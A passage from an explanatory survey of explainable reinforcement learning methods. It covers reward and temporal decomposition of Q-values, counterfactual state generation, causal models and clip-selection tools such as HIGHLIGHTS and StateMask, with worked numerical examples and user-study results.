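Each part has its own version of the Bellman equation:

Qc(state, action) = reward of type c + γ × Qc(next state, best action overall)

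The "best action overall" is the one with the highest total in the next state. Because every part uses this same action, all the parts describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this method converges to the correct value for each part when the values are stored in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the error of their network version fell almost to zero in a grid small enough to calculate the correct values exactly.

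An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), instead uses the best next action for each part separately. This can leave the agent stuck. Suppose that in the five-square game the coin is worth 5 instead of 1, γ is 0.9, and the counter is on square 4. Moving right earns the treasure and ends the game, for a value of 10. For moving left, the treasure part is 8.1, based on the agent then turning round and taking the treasure, and the coin part is 4.05, based on it carrying on to the coin. These add up to 12.15, so the agent moves left, even though it can't collect both rewards because the game ends when it reaches either one. On square 3 the same calculation favours moving right, by 12.65 to 11.79, so the agent goes back and forth between the two squares forever.

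Juozapaitis and colleagues saw a similar fault in their grid, where an HRA agent directly below a treasure kept moving into a wall instead of taking the treasure. The gold part of its Q-values included some extra gold for each of the three actions that did not end the game, because that part was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold later.

### A lander that spends fuel to avoid a crash

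To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, a program subtracts their Q-values part by part:

Δc = Qc(state, chosen action) − Qc(state, other action)

In this example with invented values, a lander is falling fast and is close to the ground:

| Part of the reward | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −10 | −60 | +50 |
| Landing bonus | 70 | 35 | +35 |
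| Fuel | −22 | −8 | −14 |
| Speed | −5 | −17 | +12 |
| Distance to pad | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Tilt | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| **Total** | **36** | **−44** | **+80** |

Firing the engine costs 14 more points in fuel but saves 50 by making a crash less likely. Six differences are still a lot to read for one decision, and some games have more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the differences needed to justify the choice:

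1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages. Here d = 14 + 4 = 18.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds d. The crash penalty is enough, since 50 is more than 18.
3. Add up the advantages in that set, leaving out the smallest, to get v. With only one advantage in the set, v = 0.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v, preferring larger ones. Here it contains only fuel.

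The explanation is therefore that the engine uses more fuel, but the lower risk of a crash outweighs the cost.

The third and fourth steps matter more when one advantage is not enough. If the fuel penalty were four times as large and the agent kept the same policy, the fuel difference would be −56 and d would be 60. The crash penalty alone would no longer be sufficient, so the set would also include the landing bonus, for a sum of 85. Leaving out the landing bonus gives v = 50, which is smaller than the magnitude of the fuel difference. The explanation would then include fuel as the reason both advantages are necessary.

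The condition that the agent keeps the same policy matters because an agent retrained with a larger fuel penalty might approach the pad differently, which would change every number in the table. The same problem arises in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), which splits the value of a player's action into parts for shots, the end of possession and keeping the ball in the attacking third. It treats changes to the weights of these parts as a test of how sensitive the values are, not as a prediction of play under other priorities.

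If the reward does not come in parts, a designer can choose other quantities for the agent to predict. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) trains a network to predict how much of each named feature will accumulate in future and calculates the Q-value from those predictions. The calculation is non-linear, so the contributions do not simply add up as they do in the lander table.

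### Finding faults in the reward and the inputs

Using these explanations, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards almost entirely determined the decisions of agents that landed safely. Near the pad, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most, the minimal explanation consisted of the rewards for speed and distance. A designer would want to know this because shaping rewards are only a training aid.

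For continuous actions such as a throttle setting, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the critic's Q-value into parts and measured the *influence* of each part on the action:

Influence(c) = λ × size of (gradient of Q − gradient of Q without part c)

The gradient shows which change to the action would raise the Q-value fastest, and λ is a fixed step size. A part can have a large value but little influence if its value is about the same for every action.

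They used this measure on a two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot stood still in many episodes. They reduced the weight of the penalty to 0.01, then gradually raised it to 1 during training. Robots trained this way made significantly more progress early on.

In Lunar Lander, the predicted value of each part of the reward generally matched what the agent went on to collect, but the predicted value of the landing bonus stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the bonus, and the agent's inputs do not change during the wait, so the agent could not tell how soon the bonus would arrive. Adding a timer to the inputs made the predictions much more accurate.

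### Explanations based on wrong values

HRA agents in Lunar Lander learned to crash. In one state shortly before a crash, the differences showed that the agent preferred doing nothing because it avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Some of the agent's values were also impossible, such as large positive values for penalties that can never be above zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these values to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, it sometimes produced small positive values that later updates amplified.

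An agent that performs well can still predict impossible values. MacGlashan and colleagues found that after their agent had learned to land, its predicted value for the crash penalty drifted above and below zero. Someone reading a bar chart of these values could conclude that the agent expected to gain points by crashing. Forcing the prediction to stay negative made it easier to interpret but did not improve the landings.

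Even a wrong value helps determine a DQN's action, so an explanation that includes it can be faithful to the agent but wrong about what will happen to the lander. Such an explanation is useful to a developer looking for the fault, but it could mislead an operator deciding whether to let the agent land. MacGlashan and colleagues warn against treating value estimates as the truth about the world. They also note that Q-values are less closely linked to actions in algorithms that train the policy on observed returns, as PPO largely does.

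### Splitting a Q-value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by when each reward should arrive. In their example, a drone can fly down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, or fly up to a treasure worth 4. With γ at 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, which look much alike. The expected rewards at each step, after discounting, are very different:

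| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers to fly down only because the coins arrive sooner.

For each action, the network outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all expected reward after that. The training target for the first output is the reward the agent receives. The target for each later output is the output before it in the next state, multiplied by γ, because a reward five steps away will be four steps away after the next move. The target for the final output is computed from the last two outputs in the next state. In experiments, the individual outputs did not converge to the right values when only the total was trained. For long tasks, each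 output can cover several steps, which keeps the network small but makes the timing less precise.

In one Space Invaders frame, the agent expected rewards about every 8 or 9 steps. Rewards during training were 0 or 1, so each expected reward is also the agent's estimate of the chance of scoring at that step. The estimates were high and precisely timed for the next two hits, but the estimate for the fourth was spread over about ten steps. In Seaquest, the agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired than if it waited, and the same rewards after that. It therefore expected waiting to delay the reward but not prevent it.

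Towers and colleagues also made separate Grad-CAM saliency maps for near and distant rewards. In Breakout, the map for the next step highlighted the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead highlighted the bricks more. An ordinary saliency map for the Q-value would combine the two.

These interpretations agree with how the games work, but the researchers mostly judged the timing from their own knowledge of them. Their numerical check compares total Q-values with those of the original agent, so it would not reveal a reward predicted at the wrong step. The plots may also be hard for other people to use. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), participants who had to identify an agent's goal from summaries of its expected rewards were right 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

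*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) applies the same idea to events as well as rewards. Its method learns the expected outcome at each step up to a fixed limit, and can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

If a simulator is available, a program can split the expected reward into parts without retraining the agent. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that controls two pumps to keep water tanks at set levels. A language model rewrites the code of the reward function so that it returns each part separately. The program then simulates what happens after an action and records each part of the reward over time. These are the rewards the policy earns in the simulator, which may differ from the values the agent learned.

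### Expected future states

Rewards do not show what the agent expects to happen before it receives them. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by its expected future states and 10 that explain it by its expected rewards.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record expected states in a *belief map*. For each action in each state, the map H holds the number of times the agent expects to make every possible move from then on, with later moves discounted. Whenever training updates a Q-value, it also moves the matching entry of H towards this target:

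Target = 1 for the current move + γ × H(next state, best action)

In the original five-square game at γ = 0.9, the map for moving right from square 2 contains 1 for that move, 0.9 for moving right from square 3 and 0.81 for moving right from square 4. Multiplying each number by the reward for its move and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is the Q-value. Yau and colleagues proved that this sum always equals the Q-value if the tables of maps and Q-values both start at zero and each move has a fixed reward.

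In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, the maps for the two best actions showed two different routes that were equally good. In another state, the map showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi where it was.

A neural network can learn the map too, but it starts from random weights, so the guarantee no longer holds. The taxi network needs 500 outputs, one for each state. Such a list is impractical for an agent that plays from the screen, so Yau and colleagues suggest predicting human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi (2023) reduce the detail differently, by adding critics that split the Q-value among sets of state transitions.

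### Can the expectations be recovered after training?

Yau and colleagues argue that, in general, the route an agent expects to take cannot be recovered from its Q-values. Their proof uses a short game without discounting. The first move is up or down and earns nothing. Either way, the agent then has a second choice, where the better move earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, and the agent breaks the tie arbitrarily. Knowing only that the starting state is worth 2 doesn't reveal which route the agent expects to take. The result applies to any problem with more than one optimal policy, and longer games can have many routes with the same value.

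Q-values can also be hard to interpret when no actions are tied. In the drone example, a Q-value of 3.26 could come from one large reward or several small ones, and Towers and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the total which rewards make it up.

Despite the proof, a person with the complete policy and an accurate simulator can still follow the agent's choices and see where they lead, as Kim and colleagues do. Yau and colleagues reply that this shows what the agent will do, which can differ from the experience it learned its values from. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past moves. Its belief map overestimated the chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. A simulation with a normal deck showed different outcomes and would not have revealed this error.

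### Requirements and effects on the score

Extra outputs can make an agent harder to train. SAC, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted, has two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the return. Their first version chose the lower estimate separately for each part. If one critic estimates two parts at 5 and −3 and the other at 2 and 1, the totals are 2 and 3, but the lower estimates for each part add up to −1. This version scored significantly worse than ordinary SAC. They fixed this by taking all the parts from the critic with the lower total, and also used a training method that reduces conflicts between the parts. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed SAC on average across eight tasks.

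Towers and colleagues started from trained DQN agents and retrained them with the extra outputs. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (387 for the original), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). The extra training may account for the gains. Training ran about 10% fewer steps per second, partly because the original agent had to run too. The explanations describe the new agent, which may not behave exactly like the original.

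| Method | What it requires | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition with a DQN | A reward in parts; training with separate outputs | Learned the best policy in a small grid |
| Reward decomposition with SAC | A reward in parts; training with separate outputs | Worse at first; slightly better than SAC after two changes |
| Temporal reward decomposition | Training or retraining with an output for each step | About the same or better in three Atari games |
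| Belief maps | Access to training; a short list of states | None, because the map does not affect the agent's learning |
| Simulated rewards by part and time | A simulator; the reward function's code | None, because the agent does not change |

The first four methods depend on learned estimates, so a user should compare their predictions with what happens when the agent runs. Simulated rewards avoid errors in the agent's values, but they are only as accurate as the simulator.

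## Finding what would have changed the action

Comparing the expected rewards of two actions shows why an agent prefers one, but not what would have to change for it to prefer the other. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that does not take the shortest path to a pill in the corner. A viewer can't tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the path. In an altered frame without the ghost, the agent takes the shortest path, so the ghost was probably the reason.

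The altered frame is a counterfactual state. Besides changing the action and staying close to the original, a good one has to be a state that the agent can reach by playing the game. The usual objective leaves out this last requirement:

Minimise distance(s, s′) subject to policy(s′) = a′

Here s is the original state, s′ is the altered one and a′ is the action the user asked about. A program often replaces the strict condition with a penalty that shrinks as a′ becomes more likely, and minimises the sum of the distance and the penalty. *Validity* is the share of altered states in which the agent chooses a′.

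### Redrawing an Atari frame

The smallest change in pixels that would change the agent's action might be a faint, meaningless speckle. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) measured distance inside the agent's network instead.

Their method uses two descriptions of each frame. One is the set of 256 numbers in the agent's last hidden layer, from which the final layer calculates the action probabilities. The other is a 16-number summary from a separate encoder. Training pushes this encoder to leave out information that another network could use to predict the agent's action. A generator then learns to redraw the frame from the summary and the action probabilities, so changing the probabilities should change only the parts of the frame that matter to the action.

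To find suitable probabilities, the program compresses the hidden-layer numbers into a point z and searches for a nearby point z′ that minimises:

‖z′ − z‖² + log(1 − P(a′ | z′))

The second term falls as the probability of a′ rises. Setting that probability to 1 would be quicker, but it can produce unrealistic images because the agent rarely assigns any action a probability of 1.

Thirty people rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The generated frames averaged 4.00 and the real ones 4.97. The difference was not statistically significant, but a gap of almost a full point is weak evidence that the two look alike. Some generated frames were impossible, such as a Seaquest screen with two copies of the player's submarine.

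In a second study, 60 people watched two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which could not see its own ship. Among the 30 who then saw counterfactual frames, the share who identified the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%, and 60% named the fault, which none had done before. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactual frames. The other 30 saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million recorded steps, in which the agent had acted differently. Their success rate went from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. These real frames always showed possible game states, but they often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, such as extra aliens.

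### Translating frames from one action to another

GANterfactual-RL treats the task like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It groups recorded frames by the action the agent took, then trains a generator G to translate a frame from one group to another. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to guess which action a frame belongs to. The generator's training combines three aims:

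1. The discriminator should take the new frame for a real one.
2. The discriminator should assign the new frame to action a′.
3. Translating the frame to a′ and back to the original action a should restore it, which keeps |s − G(G(s, a′), a)| small.

The agent labels the recorded frames but does not check the generated ones during training, so validity is not guaranteed. Validity ranged from 46% to 70% across three Pac-Man and two Space Invaders agents, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method, which is about what choosing among the five or six actions at random would give. The check is also slightly artificial, because the agents take in four successive frames and Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the generated frame, so the input showed no movement.

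The older method's 90% success rate is surprising because its validity was low. Huber and colleagues suggest that the method was good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged when it altered frames, which is enough to expose an object the agent can't see. An explanation can therefore help find one kind of fault even if most of its claims about the agent's actions are false.

The researchers set a harder task with three Pac-Man agents, one trained to eat blue ghosts, one to eat power pills and one to survive. Participants had to name the object that mattered most to each agent. Out of a possible 3 points, they averaged 0.8 with no counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. Neither method helped them choose the right agent for a given purpose, such as scoring points, or made them more satisfied. Some complained about visual glitches in the frames.

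### The nearest picture may be impossible

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) uses a game on a five-by-five board in which the agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent can shoot along a row or column if nothing is in the way, and it can chop down a tree on a neighbouring square. Trees grow only in the middle column.

Suppose the agent is on the first square of a row, a tree is on the third and the dragon is on the fifth. The agent moves right. A user might ask why it did not chop or why it did not shoot, and these altered positions would each give an answer:

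| Question | Altered position | Squares changed | Actions needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not chop? | A second tree on square 2 | 1 | Impossible |
| Why not chop? | Agent on square 2 | 2 | 1 (right) |
| Why not shoot? | No tree | 1 | 3 (right, chop, left) |
| Why not shoot? | Agent on square 2, no tree | 3 | 2 (right, chop) |

If every square covers the same number of pixels, the nearest answer to the first question adds a tree on square 2. The network may well chop in response to that picture, but no tree can grow there. The useful answer, that the agent chops when it is next to the tree, changes twice as many pixels. For the second question, the nearest picture is legal, but the agent would have to walk to the tree, chop it down and walk back before shooting.

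RACCER therefore searches through play. Starting from the current state, it builds a tree of possible action sequences and scores each one, with lower scores being better:

Score = α × R + β × F + γ × S

R is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent's own policy would take all of those actions. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ at the end. The program estimates this last probability by replaying the sequence several times. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

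In the "why not shoot?" example, suppose the policy assigns probability 0.9 to moving right, 0.8 to chopping and 0.02 to then walking back, and a felled tree has a 10% chance of regrowing at each step. With equal weights and R scaled by a limit of 20 actions, the two-action route scores 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.48. The three-action route scores 0.15 + 0.99 + 0.19 = 1.33, although its final picture is closer to the original.

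In the dragon game, all of RACCER's counterfactuals were valid and legal. Of those from GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images rather than small boards, 58% were valid and 76% were legal. But RACCER found an answer for only 75% of questions. Most of the failures concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that game. In a study with 121 participants, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the other group. When asked which of two agents suited a purpose, both groups did little better than chance.

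### Earlier actions, goals and policies

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes a method called Rewind, which goes back several steps and tries other actions from there, looking for a history that would have led to a different decision now. This suits an accident investigator, whereas RACCER's forward search suits a user who wants to know what to do next.

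An agent might have acted differently in the same state if its goal or priorities had been different. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a passenger whose automated taxi takes a longer route than expected because it is on its way to collect someone else. It would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger. Similarly, a car might have braked if it had put more weight on safety than on speed. Such claims are easiest to test when the goal or priorities are inputs to the network, because a researcher can then change them without retraining it.

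An explanation can also describe a change to the policy. *BXRL* (2026) describes a method that looks for the smallest policy change that would bring the return to a chosen level, and adapts the method to other measures of behaviour. For example, it might show that a car would collide less if it slowed down more often when the vehicle ahead is close, with its other behaviour almost unchanged. Several changes can be equally small, so the result may depend on where the search starts.

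### Causal models of actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains actions with a graph of causes and effects. Each arrow links two variables and is labelled with the action through which one affects the other. In the paper's simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, workers allow the agent to build supply depots, depots allow it to train more soldiers, and soldiers destroy enemy units and buildings. A person draws the arrows, and during training a regression for each one estimates how much the action changes the affected variable.

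To answer "why build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports only the first and last links. To answer "why not build barracks?", it also works out the conditions under which barracks would be the better choice, and reports only how they differ from the current ones. In the example, the agent has one supply depot, but the conditions for barracks include having three. The program therefore explains that the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings.

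In one study, 120 people predicted the agent's next action in eight clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". Those who saw causal explanations averaged 10.9 out of 16, compared with 8.5 for those who saw only the game. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations did not significantly increase trust.

The regressions describe how the game responds to actions, not how the network chooses them, so a causal explanation can be right about StarCraft but wrong about the agent. As a partial check, Madumal and colleagues used the regressions to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were correct about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method does not handle well.

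### Playing out the rejected action

With a simulator, a program can show what would have followed from the other action. In the method of Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, the program saves the state, forces the agent to take its second-best action, and lets it follow its policy for seven more steps. It then restores the state and plays the chosen action. A video shows both outcomes together. To pick the most informative moments, the program compares how the agent values the two final states:

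Importance = |V(end of chosen route) − V(end of rejected route)|

The researchers trained three highway-driving agents with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. In one study, 115 participants had to say which of two rewards an agent valued more. They were right 42% of the time with the videos, 45% with bar charts of the expected rewards and 64% with both. Guessing would score 50% if those two rewards were the only possible answers, and only the combination did better than that. A second study gave similar results, although 53% of its participants ranked the combination last.

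The main weakness of forcing a single action is that the agent can often undo it. When Amitai and colleagues chose moments with a large gap in Q-values, the car usually steered straight back and the two routes looked almost identical. Kim and colleagues therefore let users ask about a style of control, such as "more conservative", or a completely different policy, as well as a single action. Few papers deal with whole sequences, and Saulières counts six of these that compare an agent's sequence with a counterfactual one. Watching more behaviour does not guarantee that users understand the agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), users identified an agent's behaviour 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

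### What the surroundings should have looked like

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) added a second model that predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it. They trained it on the same experience in reverse order.

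The user names the action they wanted. The forward model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model predicts what the surroundings should have looked like beforehand. A user who can't retrain a household robot could then move an object to get the behaviour they want.

The researchers tested this on 70 people, randomly assigned to see the explanations or not. In each of four videos, an agent failed to make coffee properly in a Minecraft-like world because somebody had changed the surroundings. Everyone saw each video with four snapshots, and the explanation group also saw a generated image of what the agent expected at each snapshot. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

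| Change to the surroundings | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The explanation group also reported less mental effort and took no more time. The effect is large, but the set-up favoured the method. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one fixed layout so that any change would disrupt its behaviour. The reverse model was also trained only on that layout, so its images tended to show the original room, and participants could find the cause by spotting the difference. An agent trained in many different rooms would have no single expected layout. The study also did not measure how often the agent would take the wanted action in the generated state, or whether participants could correct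 its behaviour by changing the room.

### EARL and the cost of a possible answer

The Python library EARL offers four counterfactual methods through one interface: Rewind, RACCER, Advance (a faster forward search), and a version of GANterfactual-RL for numerical inputs. Gajcin and colleagues compared them on a PPO agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated hire scheme. The state has 38 features, and an altered state counts as possible only if it respects limits such as each station's capacity.

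| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Possible states | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 50,000 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| Advance | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| Rewind | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

The searches find states by running the simulator, so they return only possible ones, but a user has to wait at least half a minute for an answer. Even RACCER changes about 12 of the 38 features, which is a lot to read for one decision. The test also counted any change of action as a success, even if the agent would only move six bicycles instead of five. Someone who asked why the agent did not send bicycles to a particular station would need a stricter search, which might take longer or find nothing. Gajcin and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on users.

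## Selecting the moments and training experiences that explain behaviour

Before asking what would have changed an agent's action, a user has to choose which action to ask about. An agent may take millions of actions over thousands of episodes, and most are routine. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent can watch perhaps a few minutes of play, so a program has to select those minutes. A developer faces a similar problem with the agent's training history, where a few experiences among hundreds of thousands may explain a particular action.

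### Picking clips by the gap in Q-values

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, makes a short video of the moments when a wrong action would lower the agent's expected return the most. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), it scores each state by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values, as VIPER does.

These are invented Q-values for four situations in a game like Pac-Man:

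| Situation | Left | Right | Up | Highest − lowest | Highest − second highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ghost on the next square to the left | 5 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 2 |
| B. Ghosts closing in from the left and above | 20 | 62 | 25 | 42 | 37 |
| C. Quiet junction | 50 | 52 | 49 | 3 | 2 |
| D. Ghost to the right that the agent does not recognise | 54 | 57 | 55 | 3 | 2 |

While the agent plays, the program saves a fixed number of states, along with a few steps before and after each. A new state replaces the least important saved state if it has a higher importance score. Suppose the video has room for two clips and holds A, which scores 55, and B, which scores below 50. If a near copy of A then appears with a score of 50, it replaces B, and the viewer sees almost the same scene twice. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state with the most similar one already in the video. In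 this example, that is A, which scores higher than the copy, so the program discards the copy and keeps B.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the gap between the two highest Q-values. State A then scores only 2 because moving right and moving up are about equally safe, while state B still scores 37. This version also ignores actions that have low Q-values everywhere and would otherwise make every state look important.

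A badly scaled Q-value in one state would change the ranking, although multiplying all the Q-values by ten would not. Suppose the network outputs −40 for moving up in state C because the agent rarely tried that move in training. The gap becomes 92, and the video now includes this quiet junction.

State D shows a worse failure. The agent will lose a life if it moves right, but its Q-values do not reflect the danger, so the score is 3 and the clip never appears. The Ms. Pac-Man agents that showed no sensitivity to ghosts may have had this kind of fault. A viewer who sees only clips chosen using the agent's own Q-values could easily conclude that it has no such fault.

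Even an accurate score can select moments where the agent's choice is too obvious to need explaining. In a small Pac-Man game, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that states right next to food scored highly, since eating is worth much more than moving away.

HIGHLIGHTS clips help people compare agents. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that viewers of these clips correctly judged the relative skill of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training, and that other kinds of summary worked less well. But the paper describes the clips as representative of the agent's best performance, and argues that people need to see other kinds of moments to understand the agent's limitations.

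### Searching for behaviour with ASQ-IT

A user who already suspects a fault can search for it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) presents an interface in which the user describes how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For a highway-driving agent, a user might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, gets clear of it and ends in lane 4.

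Beforehand, an expert defines a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "in lane 1" and "behind a car", and a program labels every recorded frame with them. The interface translates the user's choices into linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The search then runs in two directions. Suppose five frames carry these labels:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
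|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Behind a car | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The program reads forwards until a stretch of frames satisfies the query, which happens at frame 5. It then reads backwards to find the start of that stretch, at frame 2, and plays frames 2 to 5.

In pilot studies, people typed requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which were too vague to search for. Amitai and colleagues therefore switched to drop-down menus, which still allow 30,000 queries for the highway and about 11 billion for the game Frogger. In Frogger, the agent sometimes hopped backwards for no obvious reason, and a user could check this by asking for clips of it hopping backwards with a clear road ahead.

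In two user studies, people without expertise could understand and write queries, and participants with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults with queries than with a fixed summary. Amitai and colleagues also saw participants form hypotheses about the agent and reject them after watching more clips. Users can search only recorded episodes, using only the conditions on the expert's list, and they won't find a fault that they don't think to look for.

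### Finding the steps that decide the return

Another way to choose moments is by how well they predict the result of the episode. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict an agent's final reward from a recording of the episode. The model first summarises each time step, taking account of similar steps and similar episodes. Its last layer is a linear regression with one weight per time step, and the method treats steps with large weights as important. It needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, but the steps it finds may predict the result without causing it.

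Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervene on the agent. They object to scores based on the agent's values partly because these values change little from one step to the next, which makes it hard to tell steps apart. Their method works as follows:

1. Fix the agent's policy, so that only a second network, the mask, can learn.
2. At each step, the mask reads the state and outputs 0 or 1.
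3. If it outputs 0, the agent's action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, the program substitutes a random different action.
4. Train the mask to keep the average return as close as possible to the agent's normal return.
5. Require the mask to randomise at least a set share of steps, since otherwise it could succeed by never interfering.
6. After training, use the probability that the mask outputs 0 as the importance of the state.

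In Pong, the mask learns to randomise the agent's moves while the ball travels towards the opponent, but not when the ball comes back, because a random move could then lose the point. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the original agents' by 5% on average and 15% at most.

The researchers tested the rankings by forcing the agent to act at random during the steps that each method ranked highest. Randomising the steps StateMask chose changed the final reward most in every game. However, the test favours StateMask, because its mask is also trained on the effects of random actions.

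### Attacking and repairing agents at critical steps

The same study used the rankings to attack agents by interfering at 10% of time steps, and to repair them by restarting training from the critical steps. The table shows the percentage-point change in the agent's win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, a simulated runner tries to get past a blocker. DouDizhu is a card game.

| Game | Attack guided by EDGE | Attack guided by StateMask | Repair guided by EDGE | Repair guided by StateMask |
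|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −84.9 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass | −2.6 | −35.9 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −35.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| DouDizhu | −0.3 | −29.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −83.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The effect of an attack depends on which steps it targets, as well as how many. In Pong, attacking the steps with the highest predicted value lowered the win rate by only 0.4 points. The results also depend on the set-up. In Guo and colleagues' own test, an EDGE-guided attack lowered the agent's win rate in You Shall Not Pass by 35.1 points. The repairs achieved far less than the attacks, perhaps because any bad action can lose a game, while a repair has to find a better action.

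EDGE led to a larger improvement when the fault was easier to correct. In You Shall Not Pass, an adversarial blocker beat the runner by deliberately falling over, which somehow made the runner fall too. Guo and colleagues used EDGE to find the critical steps in lost games, which were those where the blocker behaved strangely. When they hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35.3 percentage points. Hiding it at steps chosen by four other methods raised the win rate by 8.5 to 25.4 points.

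Restarting only from critical steps can make an agent overfit to them. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts a quarter or half of the training episodes from the most critical state of a recent episode and the rest normally. It also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The table compares this with other ways of continuing training; higher scores are better.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical starts only | Mixed starts, random states | Mixed starts, critical states |
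|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Defending a computer network | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Evading a malware detector (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

The last two columns differ only in how the program picks the states, so comparing them shows how much the explanation contributes. In driving, critical states account for most of the improvement. In Hopper, random states gave 86% of the improvement, so the explanation added little.

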